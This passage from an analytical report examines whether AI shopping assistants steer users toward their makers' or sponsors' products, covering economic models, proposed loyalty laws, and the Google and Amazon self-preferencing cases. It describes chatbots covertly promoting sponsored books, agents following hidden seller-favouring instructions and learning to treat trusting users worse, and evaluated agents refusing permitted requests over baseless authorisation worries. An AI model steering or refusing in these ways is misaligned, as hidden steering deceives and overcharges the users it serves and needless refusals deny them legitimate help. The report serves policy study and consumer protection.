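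Assistants of similar quality look like the first case, in which competition helps. But once an assistant has stored two years of a user's plans and preferences, a new assistant is no longer a close substitute for it. As assistants store more about their users, the market may move toward the case in which competition makes steering worse.

The model also favors competition by assuming that users learn how much each platform diverts before they join, for instance from reviews, and that the platform can't change its policy afterwards. Hagiu and Jullien note that if it could, it would divert as much as possible once users had signed up. An assistant's maker can rewrite a hidden instruction overnight. In the earlier paper, useful advice can't last at all if users can't observe its quality but have realistic expectations about the intermediary's motives, because users would assume the worst and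 the intermediary would have no reason to prove them wrong.

An assistant's maker loses something valuable if nobody trusts its advice, so it has a strong reason to show that it is honest. Charging for a subscription is one way to do that. In Hagiu and Jullien's model, platforms that charge users for access divert them less than platforms that can't, because users will pay more for a service that wastes less of their time. They compare *The New York Times*, which had a subscription and moderate advertising, with *Forbes*, which was free and made readers click past full-page advertisements. A maker funded only by subscriptions, with no shop or sponsors, would lose revenue if users complained about steering and gain nothing from the resulting sales.

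This is probably the best answer that defenders of competition have, but it faces two difficulties, the first of which is that users have to want to pay. In *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2010), Inderst and Ottaviani analyse customers who don't realise that their financial adviser has a conflict of interest. Product providers respond by raising prices and commissions, and the customers pay no direct fee for the advice. These customers are the most exposed to steering, but they have no reason to choose an adviser who charges €20 a month, because they think they already get honest advice for free.

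A subscription also removes only one motive for bias. Gambato and Sandrini (2023) model a streaming platform that charges users and pays royalties for what they watch. When royalties differ, the platform always steers users toward the cheapest content. A subscription-funded assistant might likewise favour whichever search service or catalogue costs it least to query. That would be self-preferencing only if the assistant's maker owned the favoured product, but users would get worse advice either way. Formal independence doesn't prevent bias either. *Do smarter consumers get better advice?* reports that in the German market for subsidised private pensions, both tied and independent advisers steered customers toward options that paid higher kickbacks.

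### Why rivals may keep quiet

In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explain why a rival might not tell users that an assistant is steering them, even though it seems to have an incentive to do so.

Their reasoning fits hotels well. Suppose a room costs a hotel €90 a night to provide. The hotel sells it for €75 and makes up the other €15, on average, from guests who don't think about the minibar and the parking fee until they arrive. An honest competitor charges €90 with fairly priced extras and advertises the other hotel's trick. Guests who see the advertisement learn to avoid the minibar, so they book the €75 room and bring their own water. The honest hotel wins no customers from the advertisement it paid for.

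Something similar could happen with assistants. A free assistant that earns €4 a year per user from steering can spend that money improving its service. A rival that doesn't steer has to get the €4 from another source. If the rival persuades people that the first assistant favours its maker's shop, they can buy their suitcase somewhere they trust and keep using the first assistant for everything else. Multi-homing, which usually helps competition, makes this easier.

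In Gabaix and Laibson's account, competition at least returns the hidden income to customers as cheap rooms. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (2017), by Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Takeshi Murooka, covers markets where it can't, because the price customers see is assumed to have a floor. A free assistant is already at an obvious floor, since its provider can hardly pay people to use it, though the provider can still compete by offering more. Firms at the floor keep some of the hidden income as profit, so each of them loses money if the public finds out.

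A firm compares its share of the profit from hidden steering with what it could earn by exposing the practice and selling honestly. Suppose four assistants split 1,000 users equally and each earns €4 a year per user from steering, or €1,000 a year. If one exposes the practice, none of them can steer any longer, but it wins all 1,000 users and earns €0.50 a year from each. That is only €500, so it keeps quiet. With ten assistants, each would make €400 from steering and could earn more by exposing it.

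More competing firms therefore help, but only when the product is worth selling honestly. If it is worse than an available alternative, Heidhues and his colleagues find that profitable deception can survive with any number of firms, because an honest seller would have no customers. A house-brand suitcase that is worse than others at the same price is closer to this case. Assistants themselves are clearly useful, so they are closer to the case where more firms help, though the market has few large firms.

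Rivals' complaints about Google are consistent with the theory, which predicts silence mainly among large assistants that all steer. Yelp and TripAdvisor, two of the companies that complained, had no general search engine to protect, so they had little hidden income to lose. The same would be true of a luggage brand that an assistant keeps leaving out, and a subscription-funded newcomer would also be free to talk. Still, the complaints didn't stop Google's share of US searches from rising. Rivals may find it much easier to expose a practice than to persuade users to leave over it.

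An employee who leaks an instruction to favour the company's own products also has no steering income to protect. A leak can be more convincing than a competitor's test because it may show what the company intended. Rivals' silence matters less if leaks are likely, but there is no instruction to leak when the favouritism came from training data.

### Honest advice for the careful only

The informed minority protects other users only if the maker has to treat all users alike. Taxi drivers, for example, can treat passengers differently. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that a driver has reason to take a longer route only with passengers who seem to be strangers to the city, which is why it helps to mention the route. Passengers who know the city get an honest ride, but this doesn't protect tourists.

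Experts can get customers to sort themselves without knowing which type each one is. In one version of Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, a monopolist offers two price lists. Customers who probably have a minor fault choose the list that comes with an honest diagnosis. Customers who probably have a major fault choose a cheaper deal under which they always get the expensive repair, whether or not they need it. *Too Much or Too Little?* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov, 2023) likewise finds that sellers of credence goods discriminate through the amount of advice they give. For assistants, the equivalent might be a paid version that compares products carefully and a free one that recommends the house brand without comparing.

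An assistant can also identify careful users directly from their behaviour. Someone who asks for sources, pastes in a competitor's price or questions the first answer is probably more careful than someone who always accepts the first suggestion. Income is another possible signal, and researchers have begun testing whether assistants treat richer and poorer users differently.

Steering can be profitable even if the assistant is poor at telling careful users from careless ones. In the earlier example, 100 careful users out of 1,000 kept the assistant honest, because losing them would have outweighed the €3,600 gained by steering the rest. Suppose the assistant can now recognise some of the careful users and give them honest advice. Each one it misses costs it €50. It needs to recognise only 29 of the 100, because missing the other 71 costs €3,550, which is less than the gain from steering the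 900 careless users. This holds provided that it doesn't mistake too many careless users for careful ones.

Even a maker that can't tell its users apart may give less informative advice if few of them insist on a good match. In *Inflated Recommendations* (2025), a firm's recommendations are only partly informative when the share of "picky" consumers falls below a critical level. Here too, a demanding minority protects others only if it is large enough, though picky buyers aren't necessarily informed ones.

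Mark Armstrong's *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (2015) distinguishes two ways savvy buyers can affect other buyers. With a search externality, savvy buyers improve the deal for everyone, as in Salop and Stiglitz's model. With a ripoff externality, careless buyers subsidize savvy ones, as when minibar profits keep the room cheap for guests who bring their own water.

Which of these applies to assistants depends largely on what careful users do once they notice steering. If they leave, the maker loses €50 a year from each of them and has a reason to stop steering. If they stay but ignore the shopping advice, the maker loses almost nothing, and they keep a free assistant that careless users help fund. They may then have little desire for steering to end, since the free service might get worse. In de Cornière and Taylor's model, the careful buyers in the earlier example also gained a little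 from steering, because the rival's price was lower. So a study that counts how many users notice bias can't show by itself that users who don't notice it are safe.

Personalised steering does have weaknesses. Careful users can ask a less careful friend to type the same request and compare the answers, though different answers might simply reflect different needs. A journalist can set up accounts that behave like trusting customers. A maker also needs a system to deliberately sort people into those it may steer and those it may not, and more employees would know about that system and could leak it. Once exposed, the system would be hard to explain as a mistake, and it could strengthen a legal claim by the users who got the worse advice.

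These risks are smaller if nobody designs the sorting. A maker could train its assistant to increase sales while keeping users subscribed, and the model might learn on its own that some users accept the house brand and others cancel when the assistant mentions it. The company's records would then show targets for sales and retention, both ordinary business goals.

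## The case for outside checks and legal duties

Supporters of outside checks argue that if ordinary users can't tell when an AI assistant is steering them, someone better equipped could look for it, or the law could forbid it and punish the makers who get caught. Restaurant regulation works similarly. Few customers see the kitchen, so they rely on health inspectors to look at it for them and on laws that penalize owners for dirty kitchens.

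The four main proposals are independent checkers, a legal duty of loyalty to the user, a separation between advice and sales, and a ban on companies favouring their own products.

### Independent checkers

Consumer bodies could run the repeated tests that ordinary buyers have no time for. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* project plans an open, neutral rating service that would test agents' loyalty in simulated settings, with a language model as the judge. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* describes hypothetical non-profit agents that would resist hidden kickbacks. In Greenwood's example in *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, such an agent compares dishwashers' features using the buyer's own criteria.

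A second assistant could also review the first one's advice. In the clothes-shopping experiment by Zac and Gal, users didn't notice that a chatbot was pushing them toward expensive items, but a neutral language model detected the manipulative framing with moderate accuracy.

Checkers can also find patterns that are invisible in a single conversation. When Salvi and colleagues told chatbots to promote sponsored e-books without letting users notice, the chatbots still wrote an average of 29 more words about those books than about the others. Anyone who had enough transcripts and knew which books were sponsored could measure that gap. Detecting favoritism should be easier with affiliated products, because their ownership is usually public, whereas a sponsorship deal may be secret.

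The main objection is that checkers may lack both access and good tests. Amazon blocks outside agents from its site, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). This makes it harder for a second assistant to check what the first one left out. The tests are also new. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* uses 47 scenarios, and its developers warn that the pass rates describe those scenarios rather than agents in general. They also don't yet know how much the judge's verdicts vary from run to run. Regulators have only begun to study these agents. In *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, the French Autorité de la concurrence reports an experiment on how two agents recommend products and cite their sources.

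### A duty of loyalty

A lawyer is a fiduciary, which means she has to put the client's interests before her own. Several scholars want similar duties for AI assistants. Jacob Erickson, in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, wants the fiduciary principle to guide both the design of assistants and the law that governs them.

The duty would apply even when the user seems to have lost nothing. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping agent that stays within the user's limits but has a secret instruction to prefer certain sellers, even when a lower price is available. Someone who asked for a suitcase under €120 and got one for €110 may be happy, although the agent passed over the same suitcase at €90. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, still treats this as a breach because the agent was working partly for someone else. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025)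 applies the same reasoning to a deal that pays the agent's company a commission for choosing the more expensive seller.

Agency law doesn't fit software perfectly. It mainly guards against agents who pursue their own interests, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents do this. In the suitcase example, the assistant's maker gains, rather than the assistant itself. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) would therefore impose the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. They point out that software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages.

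They doubt that courts would create such a duty on their own, so they want Congress to legislate. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent, and could not steer users toward their own or their partners' products in ways that "materially undermine" users' interests. They think disclosure alone would not be enough, because it helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and a better alternative to switch to. They would start with regulated fields such as health care and finance, so protections for purchases such as luggage might come later.

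US Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would start with online platforms, including shops. His office sums up the idea as "a duty of loyalty to their user" (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Under the June draft, an agent may not manage a user's purchases in a way that benefits the agent at the user's expense, causes foreseeable harm or goes against the user's reasonable expectations. Users can't sign these protections away by accepting terms of service. The agent must also keep records of its actions and show them to the user on request.

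The draft has some gaps. It forbids benefits to the "agent", which it defines as software, but doesn't mention benefits to the maker. The clause on reasonable expectations may close that gap, since few users expect hidden favouritism. The duties also cover only agents that a user has authorised to deal with a large online platform, so an assistant that only recommends a suitcase might not be covered.

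Another weakness is that certifiers could depend financially on the companies they certify. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would enforce the act, could let independent bodies certify agents. Courts would then presume that a certified agent complied unless someone proved otherwise. A certifier could not get most of its revenue from any single provider, but it could get a third from each of the three companies that dominate the market, and it would have little reason to be strict with any of them.

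In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Ellen Goodman (2026) raises what is probably the main objection to a duty of loyalty. An agent has to work out whether a buyer cares more about price, durability or looks, and a plausible wrong guess may be hard to tell apart from self-preferencing. The records required by Warner's draft would help only if they showed why the agent made its choice, and Goodman says reliable explanations of that kind don't exist yet.

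The idea has also fared poorly in politics. More than a decade ago, Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries", but according to Marks in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, their proposal never took hold in law. Warner formally introduced his bill on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm DWT (2026). It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

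### Separating advice from sales

Loyalty rules forbid the maker to act on its commercial motive but don't remove that motive. Salvi and colleagues suggest that regulators may instead have to require companies to separate recommendations from commercial objectives. For example, one system could choose the suitcases without data on who owns which brand, while another handled advertising and payment. The team running the first system would have no sales targets. Newspapers try to do much the same by keeping the advertising department away from reporters.

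The e-book experiment offers some support for this. When the chatbots placed sponsored books first but had no instruction to promote them, they described sponsored and other books in practically the same way. The bias in wording appeared only once the researchers gave the chatbots a commercial aim. A narrower rule against exaggerated praise might achieve little, because the best predictors of a sponsored choice were the chatbots' caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them, rather than praise.

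But separation can't remove a bias the model learned in training. The models that Song and colleagues tested preferred some shops to others without being told to, and a model can recognise a house brand by its name. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether the two teams were really separate, since both would still report to the same chief executive.

Changing how makers earn money could achieve part of the same result without anyone having to enforce a separation inside the company. DWT expects that strict loyalty duties would strain businesses that depend on targeted advertising and push them toward subscriptions or flat fees, though people who now use a free assistant might then have to pay.

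### What an authority has to prove

The simplest rule bans a company from favouring its own products, whether or not anyone can show harm. The DMA takes this approach to ranking by designated platforms. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite the DMA as a model, but their own version applies only when steering materially undermines the user's interests.

Antitrust law usually requires proof that the conduct harmed competition or was capable of doing so. To act against the maker of the suitcase assistant under Article 102 of the EU treaty, which forbids the abuse of a dominant position, a European authority would, according to Davies, have to show that the maker is dominant in some market, that its conduct departs from "competition on the merits", and that the conduct can exclude rivals. If the authority argues that the maker is using its power over assistants to win luggage sales, it would also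 have to show that assistants and luggage are separate markets.

Overcharging a million users by €20 each wouldn't by itself prove abusive self-preferencing, because that depends on the effect on rival suitcase makers. An assistant with 3% of the market could steer every one of its users without breaking the rules on abuse of dominance, because it isn't dominant.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What an authority must show | Status |
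|---|---|---|---|
| Article 102 (antitrust) | Dominant companies | Conduct that departs from competition on the merits and can exclude rivals | In force |
| DMA ranking rule | Designated large platforms | The platform ranked its own service more favourably than a similar one | In force |
| AI AGENT Act | Agents acting for users on large platforms | The agent acted against the user's interests or reasonable expectations | US bill |
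| Digital Fairness Act | Any trader with an online interface | The interface is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise distort their choices | EU proposal |

The newest of these is the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which the European Commission proposed on 11 November. It belongs to consumer law, so an authority wouldn't need to define a market or prove dominance. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), it also addresses AI agents that act on people's behalf. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a breach of the Act's new digital rules would automatically count as unfair, and that the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal.

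In the United States, the FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that its AI cases have so far mostly concerned companies that exaggerated what their products could do. Steered advice is harder to act against because, as Zac and Gal note, it can influence people through what it shows and how it frames the options, without making a false claim.

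Rules that ban conduct in advance are easier to enforce, but they also prohibit harmless conduct. In de Cornière and Taylor's model, favouring the maker's own free maps can leave users better off, but a ban would still forbid it. An authority enforcing a ban also still has to make some difficult judgements, such as whether two suitcases are similar enough that ranking one above the other amounts to favouritism.

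### When a fine can replace switching

In the earlier condition, steering pays when the yearly gain per user (G) exceeds the loss from users who leave (L × V). Enforcement adds a second cost:

G > L × V + p × F

The expected penalty is p × F, where p is the probability that an authority catches and fines the maker in a given year and F is the fine per user.

With the same invented numbers as before, steering gains the maker €4 a year per user, and departures cost it €0.68. The expected penalty therefore has to exceed €3.32. How large a fine this requires depends on the chance of getting caught:

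| Yearly chance of being caught | Fine needed per user | Total fine for 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €6.64 | €66 million |
| 10% | €33.20 | €332 million |
| 2% | €166 | €1.66 billion |

With a 10% chance of being caught each year, a maker could expect to steer for about ten years before getting caught, so the fine has to take away ten years of profit from steering. If no user ever left, the fine would only have to rise from €33.20 to €40. In this example, a strong enough authority can replace switching almost entirely.

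The 6% limit in the proposed Digital Fairness Act may be too low to deter steering. Suppose the maker's total turnover is €54 a year per user, including the €4 from steering. The largest possible fine is then €3.24 per user, which is less than the €3.32 needed to deter steering, so steering would be profitable even if the Commission imposed the maximum fine every year. The limit is much less of a problem when the assistant belongs to a larger group. If the group has a turnover of €10 billion and the same 10 million users, the maximum fine is €60 per user, and a chance of being caught of about 5.5% is enough. This helps with self-preferencing, because a company that owns both an assistant and a large shop is likely to have a high turnover.

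Warner's draft avoids the problem differently. It would require the FTC to count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, so the total can grow with the number of people steered. At €100 per user, a 3.3% chance of being caught would be enough.

Private lawsuits are unlikely to provide the missing penalty for self-preferencing. A buyer who overpaid by €20 usually doesn't know it and wouldn't hire a lawyer over it if they did. For this reason, Genasci Smith and colleagues think private enforcement is not enough on its own.

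Fines and switching can also reinforce each other, because users learn from a public decision what they couldn't see for themselves. If the decision led 5% of users to leave, the maker would lose €10 per user on the earlier figures, and the fine could fall to about €23 at a 10% chance of being caught.

### The case against

Opponents of these measures worry most that they would punish honest advice. An assistant connected to its maker's shop may have more information about stock, delivery and returns there than about any other seller, which would be a good reason to recommend that shop.

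Mistaken fines also weaken deterrence. Suppose an authority catches 10% of makers that steer users each year but also wrongly fines 4% of honest ones. Steering then adds only six percentage points to a maker's risk of being fined, and the fine needed to deter it rises from about €33 to €55 per user. An honest maker would expect to pay €2.20 per user each year in mistaken fines. It could avoid them by never recommending its own suitcase, even to people it would suit best.

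Loyalty rules could also make agents too timid. In some *Loyal Agent Evals* scenarios, the model refused requests within its remit, citing worries about authorisation that nothing in the scenario justified. Warner's bill doesn't settle who should bear the loss from an ordinary mistake. DWT gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than they expected.

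Regulators may also be unable to do what these laws require. Under the June draft, even a person who runs an agent only for themselves counts as a provider and would have to register. The FTC or a certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration, which could mean a lot of paperwork about hobbyists. Salvi and colleagues add that auditing is difficult without access to an assistant's objectives, constraints and logs. Goodman warns that the FTC has become less independent since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss its commissioners. A maker with friends in government might expect to be less likely to be fined than its competitors.

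European retailers' associations, quoted in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), want lawmakers to focus on enforcement and real gaps in the law, and to spare compliant businesses unnecessary burdens. Retailers have an interest in lighter rules, but they are partly right, since a rule that nobody enforces adds nothing to the expected penalty.

Christoph Busch, in CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), accepts that early rules could misjudge a technology that is still changing. But he thinks waiting is now the greater risk, because the EU regulated online platforms only after a few companies had consolidated their positions. He would also treat an agent built into a marketplace differently from an independent one, and an agent that asks before every step differently from one that buys on its own. His argument for acting early is stronger for a duty to keep records, which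 lawmakers could easily repeal if it proved useless, than for making a company split its assistant from its shop, which would be much harder to reverse.

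## What the search-bias cases showed

Companies ranked their own products first long before AI assistants existed, and regulators caught some of them. The best-documented cases concern airline booking screens, Google's search results and Amazon's marketplace. They all involve affiliated products rather than paid promotion, and users saw a list rather than a single recommendation. They show who noticed the bias, how long it took to prove, and what users did once they could have known about it.

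### Airline booking screens

In the 1970s, US airlines began installing computer terminals in travel agencies. American Airlines' system was called Sabre and United's was called Apollo. A travel agent typed in two cities and a date, and the system listed available flights, including those of competing airlines, in an order decided by the airline that owned the system.

In 1982 American Airlines studied how travel agents used these lists. They chose a flight from the first screen 92% of the time, and the flight on the first line more than half the time. Some of those flights were presumably the best ones. But even these professionals, who used the system all day, rarely looked far down the list.

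American first adjusted the weight of ordinary criteria, such as how close a departure was to the requested time. It later went further. When a small competitor, New York Air, began flying between New York and Detroit in late 1981, its flights soon dropped to the bottom of Sabre's list. Its bookings dried up, and it ended its eight daily Detroit flights.

The bias was easy to miss on a screen, but the airlines it hurt could see it clearly in their bookings, so they noticed it before travel agents did anything about it. American's president, Robert Crandall, acknowledged the bias, telling Congress in 1983 that the preferential display of American's flights was the "competitive raison d'être" for Sabre. Agents had little reason to change systems, since the other large ones also belonged to airlines, and switching meant breaking a contract and retraining staff.

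In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, banned system owners from using an airline's identity to order the flights on the main display and required them to reveal their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Airlines found ways around the rules. For instance, two partners could each list the same flight under their own code, so it took up two lines and pushed competitors down the screen. The US government let the rules lapse in 2004, after the airlines had sold their stakes in the systems and many travellers had begun booking online.

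Regulators banned biased flight displays about three years after New York Air's flights disappeared from view. That was quick, probably because the victims were airlines with lawyers and lobbyists, and because the culprit had admitted the bias.

### Foundem and the Google Shopping case

The Google case took much longer. Foundem was a small British price-comparison site run by a married couple, Adam and Shivaun Raff. In 2006, soon after its launch, it almost vanished from Google's results, while other search engines kept ranking it well. This suggested to the Raffs that the problem was with Google rather than their site. In November 2009 they complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law.

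Other companies joined them, including Microsoft, which had a competing search engine. Complaints from competitors made Bork and Sidak suspicious. But the Commission continued after Microsoft withdrew its complaints in 2016.

According to *Not the result Google was searching for following expensive EC shopping spree*, a summary by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, the Commission objected to Google displaying its own price-comparison service prominently, at the top of the results or to their right, while pushing competing services down the list. Google began doing this in the United Kingdom and Germany in early 2008 and had extended it to 13 countries by November 2013.

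Google may not have set out to demote rivals. *Google loses 950 million pounds as court finds shopping abuse never stopped*, an article in the advertising trade publication PPC Land, describes two of the ranking systems involved, both built to weed out low-quality pages, such as those that repeat content from elsewhere. Price-comparison sites scored badly because they mostly repeat offers from other sites. Google's own comparison service did much the same thing, but Google never applied these systems to it. A rule that looks neutral can therefore produce self-preferencing if the company exempts its own service.

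Users could easily see the box with Google's pictures and prices at the top of the page, but most never looked far enough down the results to see the demoted sites. Even the highest-ranked competitor appeared on average only on page four, according to TechCentral.ie, while about 95% of clicks went to results on the first page, according to King & Wood Mallesons.

A search result's position affects how many clicks it gets. The Commission's fact sheet, reproduced in BornCity's *EU Antitrust Commission fines Google €2.42 billion*, cites evidence that moving the first result to third place cuts its clicks by about half. Since the page is the same, the drop must come from its position and not from top results being better.

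When Google demoted competitors, traffic to certain sites suddenly fell by 85% in the United Kingdom, 92% in Germany and 80% in France, according to a copy of the Commission's fact sheet hosted on Relayto. Some sites later recovered part of their traffic, but never all of it.

Project DISCO's *The Google Shopping Decision* argues that comparison sites may have lost traffic for reasons unrelated to Google's conduct. Project DISCO is run by an industry association to which Google belongs. The article cites Streetmap, a British mapping site that blamed Google Maps for its decline but failed to convince a court. The argument is a fair one for comparison sites that declined slowly, since shoppers were also moving to Amazon. It is less convincing for a site that lost most of its visitors right after a ranking change. But even a sudden fall shows only that the demotion had an effect. A search engine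 is entitled to demote bad pages, and the legally decisive fact was that Google exempted its own pages from the demotion.

On 27 June 2017, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion and gave it 90 days to end the practice (European Commission, 2017). The decision came more than seven years after Foundem's complaint and more than nine years after the practice began in Britain. The Commission had spent part of that time negotiating with Google over a settlement, but they never reached one.

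The EU's General Court upheld the fine in November 2021, though it rejected the finding that Google had also harmed competition between general search engines. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's second appeal in September 2024. Google's conduct was illegal partly because users paid little attention to anything below the first few results, and because comparison sites depended heavily on traffic from Google that they could not replace. The court did not hold that a dominant company always breaks the law by favouring its own products.

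### Whether anyone left Google

The 2017 decision was front-page news, so it is a rough test of the argument that exposure hurts a company. In the earlier example, an assistant's maker lost between 5% and 20% of its users because of a newspaper story.

Google's share of searches didn't fall by anything like the higher figure. PPC Land reports that, in the data a Swedish court used in a later case, Google's share of phone searches never went below 96% in the UK or 98% in Sweden from 2017 to 2023, so it can't have dropped by more than four percentage points in the UK or two in Sweden. On desktop, the minimum was 82% in the UK and 85% in Sweden, which leaves room for a modest fall.

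Users may have stayed with Google for reasons other than indifference to bias. Google was the default on most phones, many people probably never heard of the decision, and some who did may have liked the shopping box. A US court later found that Google could lower the quality of its search engine without losing revenue, which suggests that users tend to stay even when the service gets worse. Still, exposing the bias did little to discipline Google, and anyone who expects exposure to discipline a dominant company has to explain why.

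### The remedy that left the box in place

The Commission told Google to treat competitors equally but let it decide how. From September 2017, Google let other comparison services bid for places in the box at the top of the page and added a small link beneath each advertisement with the name of the service that had placed it. Google said this ended the problem.

The price-comparison site PriceRunner, now owned by the payments company Klarna, disagreed. It sued Google in Sweden in 2022 and won on 1 July 2026. According to the Patent and Market Court's summary, *Google is to pay damages to PriceRunner* (2026), Google owes damages worth about 14.3 billion Swedish kronor, the largest award ever in a Swedish competition case.

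Wolters Kluwer's *Did Google's 2017 'fix' Actually Fix Anything?* explains why the court thought the abuse had continued. Users still saw the box as Google's own comparison service and used it as one. They hardly ever clicked the links naming other services. Services that bought a place in the box were acting as advertising agents for shops, and Google still demoted them outside the box. Google confirmed that it hadn't materially changed its ranking systems and declined to hand over its traffic figures.

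The unused links are probably the most relevant detail for anyone who hopes labels will help users. Google labelled every advertisement with the company that had placed it, and this hardly affected what people did. The labels contained no warning of bias, so the case isn't a direct test of disclosure. But someone who ignores the name of a comparison service on a search page may well ignore a notice that a suitcase comes from the assistant maker's own shop.

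Competitors had been making the same complaint for years. Hausfeld's *Google's (Non-) Compliance with the EU Shopping Decision* (2020), a study hosted by a law firm, used data from 25 comparison services to examine whether Google had obeyed the decision. The Commission never said that Google had complied, though it didn't formally declare non-compliance. When the Swedish court asked about this, the Commission explained that it had kept requesting changes and had taken the coming DMA into account.

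PriceRunner won only part of its claim. It had asked for about four times what it was awarded, and the court made it pay a substantial part of Google's legal costs. Both sides had hired economists to estimate how much traffic PriceRunner would have had if Google had behaved lawfully. The court found neither estimate reliable. Even with 15 years of data and a public finding of abuse, it had to make its own estimate by comparing PriceRunner's traffic with the growth of online shopping as a whole.

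Google plans to appeal, according to PYMNTS. In separate proceedings, it told a tribunal in June 2026 that it had acted to end the anticompetitive practices (Law360, *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*). Other claimants may follow PriceRunner. Comparison services from Germany to Sweden have already won hundreds of millions (Euronews, *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine*, 2026).

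These lawsuits qualify the argument about private enforcement in the case for legal duties. A buyer who overpaid by €20 won't sue, but a competitor that lost most of its visitors might. The PriceRunner award alone is more than half as large as the Commission's 2017 fine. But a competitor can sue only if it can show a loss.

### Why the United States closed its case

The FTC looked into much the same conduct and reached the opposite conclusion. After 19 months and more than nine million pages of documents, its commissioners voted unanimously in January 2013 to close the search-bias part of their inquiry.

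In its *Statement Regarding Google's Search Practices*, the FTC found that Google had changed its results page mainly to improve it, and that any harm to competitors was incidental. The evidence suggested that users had probably benefited from seeing Google's specialised results near the top. Other search engines had made similar changes, as one would expect if users liked them. The FTC also didn't want to second-guess a company's product design when the company had a plausible justification for it.

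The decision was less clear-cut than the unanimous vote suggests. In 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* obtained part of a memo that FTC staff had written in 2012. The staff called the favoured display a close question and advised against suing over it, but recommended suing over other conduct, such as Google's copying of content from competitors.

The two authorities partly asked different questions. The FTC asked whether Google had made its product better for users, while the European Commission asked whether Google had held competitors to a standard that it didn't apply to itself. Both authorities could be right, since a shopping box may help users and still displace a service that would have helped them more.

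The FTC's evidence about users was also weaker than it sounds, because people may have clicked on Google's box either because they liked it or merely because it was at the top. A search engine can test this by keeping the box in the same position and changing its contents.

### Measuring bias from outside

Michael Luca, Tim Wu and colleagues ran such a test in *Does Google Content Degrade Google Search?* (2015). They studied local searches, such as those for a restaurant or a doctor, where Google showed a prominent box containing its own reviews. They randomly assigned participants to see either the page as Google displayed it or a version whose box drew on reviews from across the web, chosen by Google's ordinary ranking. People were about 40% more likely to click on the box when it included other companies' content.

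Several of the researchers worked for Yelp, whose reviews would have gained from the change, and a click doesn't show that somebody found a better restaurant. The result is still a serious problem for the FTC's reasoning. Users may have preferred Google's box to no box, but they seem to have liked a fairer box even better. Participants who saw only Google's content had no way of knowing what the fairer box would have shown them.

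In *Design of Search Engine Services* (2016), Benjamin Edelman and Zhenyu Lai measured how the favoured placement of Google's flight-search box affected clicks on the rest of the page. For a period, Google showed the box for some queries but not for very similar ones, which created a natural experiment. When the box appeared, clicks on paid advertisements rose by more than half, and clicks on unpaid results fell by about the same number.

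Paid clicks apparently rose because Google's box took up the space where travel sites would have appeared for free, so some people reached those sites through advertisements that the sites had to pay Google for. The gain from steering (G in the earlier inequality) can therefore be larger than the profit on the favoured product. A study that counts only how many people bought the maker's suitcase would miss any money the maker earns from other luggage brands that now have to pay to be seen.

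Amazon's marketplace is closer to the suitcase example, because Amazon sells its own brands there. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay asked shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded their searches and the products Amazon showed them, in order. Amazon's brands ranked higher than other products with similar observable features. The boost was 30% to 60% as large as the one Amazon gave sponsored products.

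The researchers could compare products only on observable features, such as price and ratings, but Amazon may also know which products customers return or buy again. If its own brands do better on those measures, they could deserve part of the boost. The study is therefore good evidence that Amazon gives its brands better placement than they appear to deserve, but weaker evidence that shoppers are worse off.

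Journalists at *The Markup* had found something similar in 2021 with a simpler method. They ran thousands of popular searches on Amazon. Amazon's own brands and products sold exclusively by Amazon made up 5.8% of the products in the sample but appeared first 19.5% of the time.

These researchers needed a list in a fixed order, the features of the products on it, and some variation in what users saw, but they did not need to see the company's code.

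### The 2026 decision under the Digital Markets Act

The EU wrote the Digital Markets Act partly to avoid repeating the Google Shopping case. The first decision against Google under the act's ranking rule came on 23 July 2026, with a fine of €460 million. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) also announced a separate €430 million fine for restrictions on app developers in Google's app store.

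According to PPC Land's account of the 153-page decision in *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the European Commission found that Google favoured nine of its own services: products, flights, trains, hotels, local places, Google Maps, translation, sports results and games. The games include a version of solitaire that appears at the top of the page when someone searches for the game.

The Commission applied a three-part test. The table shows how the test worked for Google and how it might work for an assistant whose maker also owns a shop, if the rule applied to that assistant.

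| What the Commission has to show | Google's hotel results | A shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The company offers a separate service within or beside the ranking | Users can filter hotels and compare prices without leaving the page | Likely, if the assistant shows products from its maker's shop and takes orders for them |
| Other companies offer similar services that the platform also ranks | Hotel-comparison sites appear as ordinary links | Yes if the assistant lists other shops, but unclear if it never searches them |
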